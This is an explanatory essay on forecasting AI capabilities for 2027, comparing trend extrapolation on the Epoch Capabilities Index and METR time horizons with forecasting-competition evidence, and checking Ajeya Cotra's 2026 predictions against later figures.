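# Forecasting the next year of AI: steady progress as a baseline and the weight of dramatic change

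## What does a baseline forecast for the next year of AI say?

A baseline forecast is the prediction a forecaster makes before considering any special reason for change. In artificial intelligence (AI), the prediction is usually that the systems companies release next year will improve on this year's by about as much as this year's improved on last year's. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, counts this kind of extrapolation as one of two common ways to forecast AI. The other is to reason from first principles about what machines should be able to do, based on facts such as the computing power of the human brain or the amount of training data available for a task.

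Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, keeps an index of how capable AI models are and fits a straight line to the record scores. The line is at about 170 for the end of 2026, and the baseline forecast extends it at the same slope to about 184 for the end of 2027. The hard question is how far a forecast for 2027 should depart from that line, and on what evidence. Progress could slow down or speed up somewhat. There could also be dramatic change, meaning an outcome far outside what the recent trend and its normal errors allow, such as the full automation of AI research within the year.

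Some writers use "baseline" to mean their considered opinion about where AI will end up. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay from 2025, expects progress to continue but doubts that any known method leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across all mental work), and calls this "my current baseline prediction". A baseline in the sense above is the forecast made before weighing any such opinion.

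### Three forecasts that sound alike

Someone who says that nothing surprising will happen in AI next year could mean that some quantity will stay at today's value (a no-change forecast) or that it will keep changing at its recent rate (a trend forecast). Many people mean something looser, that ordinary life will change little, with people doing much the same jobs and politics mostly about matters other than AI.

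A no-change forecast and a trend forecast can differ widely after only a few months. At the start of 2026, the highest score on Epoch's index was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, and the record had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. For early September 2026, the no-change forecast is 154 and the trend forecast is about 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

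The claim about ordinary life is separate from the claim about what AI will be able to do. Ajeya Cotra, the forecasting researcher who wrote that blog post, thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen by the end of 2026, while also expecting AI to manage programming tasks five times as long as before. Working life could also change a good deal in a year when no better model appears, because businesses are still finding uses for the models they already have.

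### How progress is measured

Most figures about AI progress are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems scored from 0% to 100%. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on the same ones. Models get higher scores for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In theory, ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch recalculates all the scores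 when new results arrive, so a model's score can differ slightly between editions. Like the benchmarks it combines, the index can be skewed by developers tuning a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (or 80% of the time, where stated). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the turn of 2026, so METR would expect it to succeed at about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert that long. These experts are new to the code, and Rob Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that an employee who knew it well might need much less time, perhaps a tenth in some cases. He also reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always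 completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters describe their growth by its doubling time. Every trend forecast depends on the period chosen to measure that doubling time, even if the forecaster doesn't mention the choice. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and four months since 2024. At the faster rate, AI reaches tasks that take a person one working month by the end of 2027, and at the slower rate by the end of 2029.

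"Steady progress" on the ECI and "exponential growth" in the time horizon can describe the same year. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would equal 2.8 doublings, or tasks about seven times as long each year. That is close to the factor of eight that results from doubling every four months.

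Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than what the company actually earned over the year. By Cotra's account, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together took in about $17 billion in 2025, but their December revenue times twelve was $30.5 billion. Growth rates over short periods can mislead even more, and a forecast that simply extends them can be dramatic. Wiblin calculated in July 2026 that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had in the preceding months, it would equal world GDP in early 2028.

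### A steady index and a leaping test score

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch added its hardest level, Tier 4, in the summer of 2025. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98%. The more exact figure is 97.6%, according to a copy of OpenAI's table on the website of the software vendor Vellum.

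The scores from early 2026 and from September come from different versions of the test. Digital Applied (2026) reported that an audit by Epoch had found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. The corrected version of June 2026 has 43 problems in Tier 4. The correction raised scores across the board, but it can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the early Tier 4 problems were faulty and models got all of those wrong, a score of 10% on the full set would be about 17% on the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

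The ECI rose at an even pace through all of this. Epoch's explanation is that the score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the index goes up:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ECI − m)))

Here m is the index value at which a model gets half the problems right, and k sets how steep the curve is. A few extra points on the index raise the score a lot near m but very little well below it. Well above m, the score is already close to its maximum, so extra points add little there too. The table compares five models with a curve that has m = 156 and k = 0.4. These values are illustrative and produce a curve close to the data; Epoch fits its own values.

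| Model | Released | ECI | Tier 4 score | Illustrative curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | below 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | about 75% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 87.8% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 73.2% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 97.6% | 98% |

The first two Tier 4 scores are from The Decoder, and the others are from Vellum's copy. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 are less than nine ECI points apart, which is a little over seven months of progress at the recent rate. Between those two scores on the index, Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to three-quarters solved. The spring of 2026 would have looked like an upheaval to someone watching only Tier 4, but like an ordinary few months to someone watching only the ECI.

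Claude Opus 5 fits the curve badly. It scores within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the index but almost fifteen percentage points lower on Tier 4. A single index averages over strengths and weaknesses that can be large. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

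A forecast in early 2026 that Tier 4 scores would not change was about as wrong as it could be. The same forecast for 2027 is almost certain to be right, but we would learn almost nothing about AI from it, because a model already scores 97.6%, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Test scores and ordinary life

In 2025, AI test scores, revenue and public attention grew at very different rates. Epoch AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath (the three original tiers) rose from 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, though more than half of that gain came within days, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem rose only from a little over 0.4% to about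 0.6%. This share is a crude measure of AI's effect on daily life, since a person can use AI every day at work and still worry more about prices.

Results from real workplaces are also more modest than benchmark results. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead the ECI. Epoch is a single research organisation, so results may differ in other workplaces. Wiblin describes a messier trial, in which the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI arranged the electricity and broadband and managed two baristas over a chat program. But it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way of cooking, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin notes that plenty of cafés run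 by people also fail, and he thinks AI is clearly getting better at this sort of work. Nobody has managed to measure whether it is improving faster or more slowly there than on well-specified tasks.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast gives a range of outcomes as well as a single number. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. In a survey, "the median forecast" means the middle answer among the participants. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value, normally with a 10% chance that the value falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. Some forecasters instead give their 20th and 80th percentiles, as Cotra does for 2026, and that range covers only 60% of the probability.

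Intervals need not be symmetrical. Epoch's trend line for the ECI reaches 169.9 on the last day of 2026, and its 90% interval for a new record model at that date runs from 166.2 to 176.3, which extends further above the line than below it. A score of 174 would be high but within the trend's normal error, while a score of 190 would be dramatic change.

The resolution is the recorded outcome used to score the forecast, and it often causes trouble. One question in the 2025 survey that Epoch analysed was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question had no answer. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch changed the recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

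### Jumps and changes of rate

Progress can depart from its trend through a jump or a change of rate, and a forecaster should treat the two differently. A jump is a single step that delivers much more progress than the trend predicted for that moment, after which the old pace resumes. A change of rate is a lasting speed-up or slowdown. Suppose an index stands at 150 and has been rising by 14 points a year. A jump would be a new model adding an extra 7 points during the first year, while a change of rate would be the pace rising to 21 points a year and staying there.

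| | Old trend | Jump of 7 points | New rate of 21 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| After one year | 164 | 171 | 171 |
| After two years | 178 | 185 | 192 |
| After three years | 192 | 199 | 213 |

Both cases reach 171 after one year, so a forecaster can't tell a jump from a change of rate using the yearly figure alone. But the forecast for the following year is 185 after a jump and 192 after a change of rate.

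Progress seems to have moved to a faster rate when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in late 2024, and Epoch AI finds the speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, looks more like a one-time jump. According to Wiblin, it represented roughly six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but the pace seemed to return to its earlier rate over the next two months, when Anthropic released the successor as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He attributes the jump to Anthropic training an unusually large model earlier than past scaling would have suggested. He had only two data points, two months apart, and wrote that nobody should be shocked if Anthropic's next release shows a renewed speed-up.

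## Why expect the coming year to continue the trend of the last?

The baseline forecast is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise from about 170 at the end of 2026 to about 184 at the end of 2027. People give four main reasons to expect roughly this. Simple forecasting methods have a good track record, and a year leaves little time for anything fundamental to change. Past predictions that AI was about to stall or take off often reflected the mood of the moment more than the data. And society takes years to adopt a new technology, however good it is. These arguments support different forecasts, and the last one concerns the adoption of AI rather than its capabilities.

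### The record of simple methods

Since 1981, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has helped run a series of contests called the M-competitions. Contestants receive the past values of many real series, such as a company's sales or a country's output, and try to forecast values the organisers have held back. The fourth contest, M4, used 100,000 series and had six entries that relied purely on machine learning. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six was more accurate than a simple combination of standard methods, and only one beat a no-change forecast adjusted for the seasons. More complicated methods can still win, and the two best entries in M4 learned from many series at once, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021).

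The accuracy of a no-change forecast depends on the kind of series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, found that methods with a trend nearly always beat the no-change forecast on yearly series, which typically grow. The no-change forecast was very hard to beat on daily series, which are largely financial. After the competition, they built a simple method that extends each series by half its average past growth, with a small correction for the latest error. Its errors across all the M4 series were about 13% smaller than those of the no-change forecast.

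Halving the growth is a crude form of damping, which means continuing a trend but assuming that it will weaken. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, reviewed eight papers that compared forecasts with and without damping. Damping improved accuracy in all but one of them and cut errors by 12% on average. For the ECI, halving the trend would give a forecast of 177 for the end of 2027 instead of 184. In 2026, halving the trend would have made the forecast less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, when the trend was 15.5 points a year. Continuing that trend would have given a forecast of about 166 for early September, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored, while halving it would have given only about 160. But this is a single case, and damping improves accuracy only on average.

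Armstrong and colleagues would not necessarily damp the trend in AI. They first defined a conservative forecast as one that predicts less change when the forecaster is uncertain, but they dropped this definition because it led to contradictions. Their final definition is a forecast that fits everything known about the situation. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that computer performance doubles roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist, so they thought that predicting a slowdown without strong evidence would not be conservative. Someone who wants to extend the AI trend at its full slope needs similar grounds for thinking that its causes will last through 2027, and the M-competitions can't provide them.

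The "golden rule" in their title is to be conservative in this broad sense, and they break it down into 28 guidelines. Of the 105 papers they found that tested at least one guideline, 102 gave support, and they estimate that ignoring a single guideline raises the error by more than two-fifths on average. Green and Armstrong (2015) even advise clients to accept forecasts only from simple procedures with evidence behind them. The 102 supporting papers make the evidence look more solid than it is, because only 20 of the guidelines have a measured effect on accuracy, and for ten of those the measurement comes from one paper.

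Other forecasting researchers had reservations about the rule. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, warn against applying it automatically, because no single way of extrapolating suits every problem. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, raise the problem of highly improbable events, the objection that matters most for AI. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, reply that forecasters should provide expected values and confidence intervals, and that decision-makers shouldn't adjust these for possible unusual events. But they agree that researchers still need to find out whether the rule works for intervals and probability forecasts. Most forecasting methods are bad at estimating uncertainty. The University of Nicosia reports that the two most accurate entries in the M4 forecasting competition were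 the first methods it knew of that didn't considerably understate it.

The record of simple methods is therefore a good reason to put a trend forecast, perhaps a damped one, in the middle of the range, but we can't learn much from it about how likely the extremes are.

### A year is short

A company that wants to train a much larger model in 2027 needs chips, buildings and staff, and it can't get most of these in a few months. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. Much of the equipment bought with that money will still be running in 2027, since many AI chips stay in heavy use for six years or more. Nobody can suddenly order far more chips, because the number of machines that print advanced ones grows by only about 20% a year. Spare capacity also seems scarce, since the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December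 2025 and the summer of 2026.

The world's supply of computing power for AI has nevertheless been tripling every year, and steady progress may depend on such growth. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Wiblin loosely calls this a 365-fold increase in productivity, and says it has only kept progress roughly constant because the problems get harder as the field advances. If he is right, forecasters can roughly estimate how fast AI will improve next year from how fast the inputs will grow. Companies have already settled many of next year's inputs.

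This argument's weak point is the step from inputs to results. Reasoning models came from a change in how companies trained and used their models, and by Wiblin's reading the ECI then rose two to three times as fast as before. Companies could also get more out of their existing chips by letting models think for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI costs about 3% as much as a person on the tasks in METR's test, so a company could let a model work about 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a human expert. Wiblin expects this to give a one-time gain, and not always a large one. AI that speeds up AI research could raise results for longer.

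Companies' existing commitments are better evidence against a slowdown in 2027 than against a speed-up, and they are weaker evidence against a slowdown in later years. AI companies have been growing partly by taking over chip production that used to go to phones, personal computers and gaming, and Wiblin expects that by 2030 there will be much less left to take. A slowdown would then be quite likely unless something new turns up. Existing commitments therefore support forecasting that computing power will follow its trend in 2027, with a less precise forecast for capabilities.

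### The swing of late 2025

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new tools to alien technology. Wiblin, who tells this story, had researched a video on why experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier, but opinion reversed just as he was finishing the video.

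The gloom in October came largely from GPT-5, which the public saw as a flop, and from a series of podcast interviews about abilities that AI seemed to lack, such as learning continually on the job. The enthusiasm in December was mostly about Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish sizeable programming projects alone. Both models score 150 on the ECI. GPT-5 was on trend when it came out, and the index kept rising at about the same pace throughout. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles in the meantime, and developers had just done more of the same kind of training with more computing power.

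Experts in other fields also tend to give too much weight to recent events. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that showed this in 27,000 political and economic forecasts made by 284 experts over 20 years. In October 2025, someone who simply extended the trend in AI progress would have been more accurate than someone who shared the general pessimism.

But the programmers who changed their minds in December had noticed a real change. The rising price of chips suggests that people were using AI more, as well as talking about it more. Wiblin thinks models had become reliable enough at each step of a long task that handing over the whole task finally saved time. A small improvement in reliability can have this effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such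 tasks, and one that does so 99.5% of the time will finish 61%. So what people find AI useful for can change suddenly even when progress on an index is steady.

One swing of opinion also can't show that predictions of a wall are always wrong. People had been making them for years, as Wiblin says, and progress never stopped, but a prediction of this kind can fail many times before it comes true. A stronger objection to many of them is that they use very little data. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expects people to broadly acknowledge by the end of 2027 that large language models are levelling off. He says this is subjective intuition from using the models for programming. His main prediction, that nothing particularly scary will happen, is a forecast of a slowdown rather than a baseline forecast, because it depends on that plateau.

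The lesson of late 2025 is that a measured trend is a better guide than the prevailing mood when forecasting that same measure. The trend helps less in forecasting when people will start to find AI useful for a new kind of work.

### Society adopts technology slowly

The best-known statement of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning these into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Adoption is slow, they argue, because organisations, laws and habits have to change along with the technology. They cite electricity as one precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around it, which took decades. They expect caution to slow adoption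 further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Survey data from American firms are consistent with steady progress. On one US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would rise another six points in a year, and most firms still wouldn't be using AI. But a firm counts as a user whether it has reorganised a whole department or has one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs have changed.

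Spending has grown much faster. Wiblin calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tripled over the six months to mid-2026, an annualised growth rate of 700%. Some of this revenue comes from consumers and from customers outside the United States, but the contrast with the Census figure still suggests that existing users are buying much more AI, while new users arrive gradually.

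Even a real effect on the whole economy would be hard to see in a single year. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years, and Erdil reconstructs the calculation. About 20% of work, measured by wages, is exposed to automation by language models, and automating it would be worth the cost in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Firms save about 30% of the labour cost on those tasks. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and the same spending buys 17.6% more. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8% over the decade, which is close to Acemoglu's own figure and less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Official statistics are far too rough to detect that. Armstrong and colleagues mention a study of US data from 1961 to 1996 in which revisions to the first estimate of quarterly growth ranged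 from a decrease of 6.2 points to an increase of 7.5 points. We should therefore expect a year of normal output figures if Acemoglu is right, and also if AI's effect is several times larger than he thinks.

Erdil objects that Acemoglu's number assumes AI will only get better at what it already does, which he finds implausible over ten years. The assumption is more reasonable for one year. A stronger objection is that some dramatic changes wouldn't need wide adoption. A few companies that are very keen to adopt their own products could fully automate AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary life in 2027 to look much like it did in 2026, but not to expect any particular score on the ECI.

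### Which past should the forecast continue?

All of this assumes that some set of past cases resembles AI in 2027, and forecasters disagree about which set (the reference class) to use. The choice affects even the undramatic forecasts. For each of three reference classes, the table takes a method that did well in that class and applies it to the ECI, starting from 170 at the end of 2026.

| Reference class | What did well there | ECI at the end of 2027 |
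|---|---|---|
| Daily series in M4, largely financial | No change | 170 |
| Yearly series in M4 | About half the past growth | 177 |
| Moore's Law | The full past growth | 184 |

Each row is half a year of progress ahead of the one above it. Results from forecasting contests don't settle which row to choose. Makridakis and colleagues warn that findings from the fifth M-competition, which used 2016 sales from ten American stores, would not necessarily apply to a grocer in China, or even to another American grocer in 2021. The general findings of M4 cover many more kinds of data, but an AI capability index is very different from most of them. The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* mentions a similar complaint from 1983, when Newbold argued against using a single competition to settle such a complex issue.

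Someone who expects dramatic change might reject all three rows, because none of those series measured a technology that could soon do most of the research behind its own progress. Green and colleagues object to claims that "this situation is different", which they think give forecasters an excuse to ignore what they know. Armstrong and colleagues point to investors in Dutch tulips and dot-com shares who also believed their situation was different. Moore's Law is a partial precedent, because engineers used computers to design better computers for decades and the trend stayed steady. But those engineers still did much of the thinking themselves, and the disagreement is about what happens when people no longer need to.

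Using several past cases can make the choice less arbitrary. In research that Armstrong and colleagues describe, experts predicted the decisions made in eight conflicts, such as takeover battles and labour disputes, by listing similar past conflicts and rating how similar they were. Their errors were 25% smaller than those of random guesses, and 39% smaller among experts who could think of at least two similar cases. Experts who didn't use this procedure did little better than guessing. Nobody has shown that the procedure works as well for trends in technology.

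A forecaster also has to decide how much past data to use. Armstrong and colleagues recommend the longest series of valid and relevant data, partly because forecasters who can choose any starting point can get the answer they want. They cite a model of birth rates that predicted a rise when researchers gave it five years of data and a fall when they gave it thirty. Castle and colleagues found a case where more data made forecasts worse, using simulated series that resembled the yearly data in M4, including a 1% chance each year of a very large shock. Their best method had an average error of 22.5% when it used all 250 years of history and 14.0% when it used only the last 40.

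For AI, the main question is whether the trend should include the years before reasoning models. If the ECI used to rise at a half to a third of its present rate, as Wiblin's reading implies, it rose about 5 to 7 points a year. Extending that slope from today's level gives 175 to 177 at the end of 2027. Time horizons would grow to 3.3 times their current length in a year at the older rate of doubling every seven months, compared with 8 times at the recent rate. The recent rate seems the better choice for 2027 because it has a plausible cause and has lasted 27 months, more than twice the length of the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues advise damping the trend when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, which would apply to a forecast for 2030 but not to this one.

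A long record of ordinary years can't rule out a first exception. Suppose a field has had fifteen ordinary years in a row. If the chance of a dramatic year was always 1%, that run had an 86% chance of happening. If it was 5%, the run still had a 46% chance, so the record barely helps us choose between the two. An annual chance of 20% is much harder to believe, because the run would have had only a 3.5% chance. These calculations hold only if the chance stays the same from year to year. If it grows as AI gets better at research, we can learn very little about 2027 from the early years, when AI could contribute almost nothing.

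### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Erdil thinks that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. It omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. Someone extending the trends in Ng's table would have predicted better versions of the 2016 systems and missed the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

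For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil suggests using the human brain as a guide to their difficulty. He estimates that AI developers already have enough computing power to match a brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using, by his estimate, at most 10^45 calculations. Developers had used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025, and he expected this total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If the amount needed is equally likely to be any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, a thousandfold increase covers three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

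That is a little under 2% a year if spread evenly over almost six years. Erdil considers 10% too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, though he doesn't say by how much. The calculation is very rough, and a different upper limit would change the answer. But it shows that someone can reject extrapolation over ten years and still think a dramatic change is unlikely in any particular year. Erdil's advice against relying on current trends applies to forecasts more than a few years ahead.

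The two methods can still give different forecasts for 2027 on tasks that AI does badly. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. According to Wiblin, the best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Another $9,000 gain by mid-2027 would bring the models to about $19,000, still far below the human estimate, while another tenfold improvement would bring them to about $100,000, well above it. Two data points aren't enough to show which kind of growth to expect, so a forecaster has to look at why the models fall short. Wiblin thinks it's because they don't step back and work out how to maximise their profit, as any sensible person would. He doesn't know how far the training that made them good at programming will also teach them to do that.

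## How is a trend turned into a forecast with an error range?

After deciding which part of the past to extrapolate from, a forecaster must still choose what to measure, on what scale, over how many years, and how wide to make the error range. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are a good worked example because she gave numbers and we can already check most of them. She published them on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, along with low probabilities for extreme events such as the full automation of AI research.

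### The measure

Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with its 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone tracking only the 80% horizon would have thought the release unremarkable.

These two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. The gap is usually smaller. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds that requiring 80% success delays month-long tasks by a few months on the recent trend and by around a year on the slower trend since 2019.

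Both horizons come from benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that these horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. By his account, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, an accurate forecast of METR's measure could still be a poor forecast of how much research an AI can do alone.

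### The scale

Forecasters try to find a scale on which past progress looks like a straight line. For time horizons and revenue, that scale is logarithmic, meaning that equal distances represent equal ratios. The gap between one hour and two hours is as large as the gap between ten and twenty. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons for this reason.

Extending a trend by adding a fixed amount gives a very different forecast within a year from multiplying by a fixed factor. According to Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes. By late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon about 4 hours longer, or 7.2 times as long. Adding the same amount over the next eleven months gives 9 hours, while multiplying by the same factor gives 35 hours. Only two and a half months later, METR put Anthropic's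 next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, already above the 9 hours that adding had forecast for the full eleven months.

Error ranges also become ratios on this scale. If a forecast of 24 hours could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range is 12 to 48 hours, and it extends twice as far above 24 as below it.

Benchmark percentages need a different scale because they can't go above 100%. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), the ratio of problems solved to problems missed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, about as much as going from 10% to 20%, which raises them by 0.81. Going from 96% to 98% also raises them by 0.71, because it halves the problems missed.

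Log-odds fit the way Epoch builds its index. Epoch's S-shaped curve for each benchmark, rearranged, becomes:

log-odds of the score = k(ECI − m)

If the index rises in a straight line over time, the log-odds of the score on each benchmark should too. On FrontierMath's three original tiers, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in the year to December 2025. Extending the percentages in a straight line gives 79% a year later and an impossible 118% the year after, while extending the log-odds gives 96% and then 99.9%.

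Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of perhaps 80%, lower than 96%. She forecast an ECI of 169, which corresponds to about 85% on Epoch's curve, and lowered that figure because she thought progress would slow near the top. The ECI is probably a better starting point than the benchmark's own 2025 trend, because that trend includes the sudden gain from o3, while the ECI averages such gains over many tests.

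Fitting a curve still takes more than a couple of data points. Epoch AI lists two small versions of GPT-5, one with an ECI of 138.8 and a FrontierMath score of 8%, the other with an ECI of 142.0 and a score of 19%. A straight line in log-odds through those two models reaches a score of 85% at an ECI of about 152, which is 17 points too low by Cotra's reading of the full curve.

Log-odds also exaggerate the effect of luck when scores are near 0% or 100%. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, so a model that solves one scores 2.3% and one that solves two scores 4.7%. On the log-odds scale, that one extra problem looks like substantial progress. A forecaster should therefore fit the trend mainly to scores well away from either end.

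### The fitting window

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard last updated in December 2025, reports that the ECI grew by 15.5 points a year from the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The later figure of 14 points a year covers the period since September 2024. Epoch AI gives only 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

The date of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the data used to fit the trend start before the speed-up, they mix two rates and the slope is too low. Starting long after the speed-up leaves so little data that one unusual model can change the result.

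Someone could now argue for starting the window in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a report that METR published on 5 November, after an investigation of almost three months inside Anthropic. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

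That figure is for one company, and part of its speed-up came from catching up with the leading models. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public model went from 150 in November 2025 to about 174 a year later, while the record across all companies went from 154 to about 174. The record rose by about 20 points, 1.4 times the usual 14. METR says the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

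The data that matter most here are private. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't fit the trend themselves. The public record since October 2025 covers only fourteen months, and a forecaster who starts there is assuming that the latest year is typical.

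### Cotra's forecasts against the latest figures

The table compares Cotra's median forecasts for 31 December 2026 with the most recent figures. Her ranges run from her 20th to her 80th percentile.

| | Value when she forecast | Median | Range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record | 154 | 169 | none given | about 174 (late November) |
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours | roughly 16 hours (May), near the limit of METR's tests |
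| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | about $131 billion without xAI |

**ECI.** Her forecast matches the simplest calculation, which adds a year's growth of 15.5 points to 154 and gives about 169. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's paper on the method behind the index, calls extending the trend this way a "naive forecast". The naive forecast was almost exactly right in early September, but by late November the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

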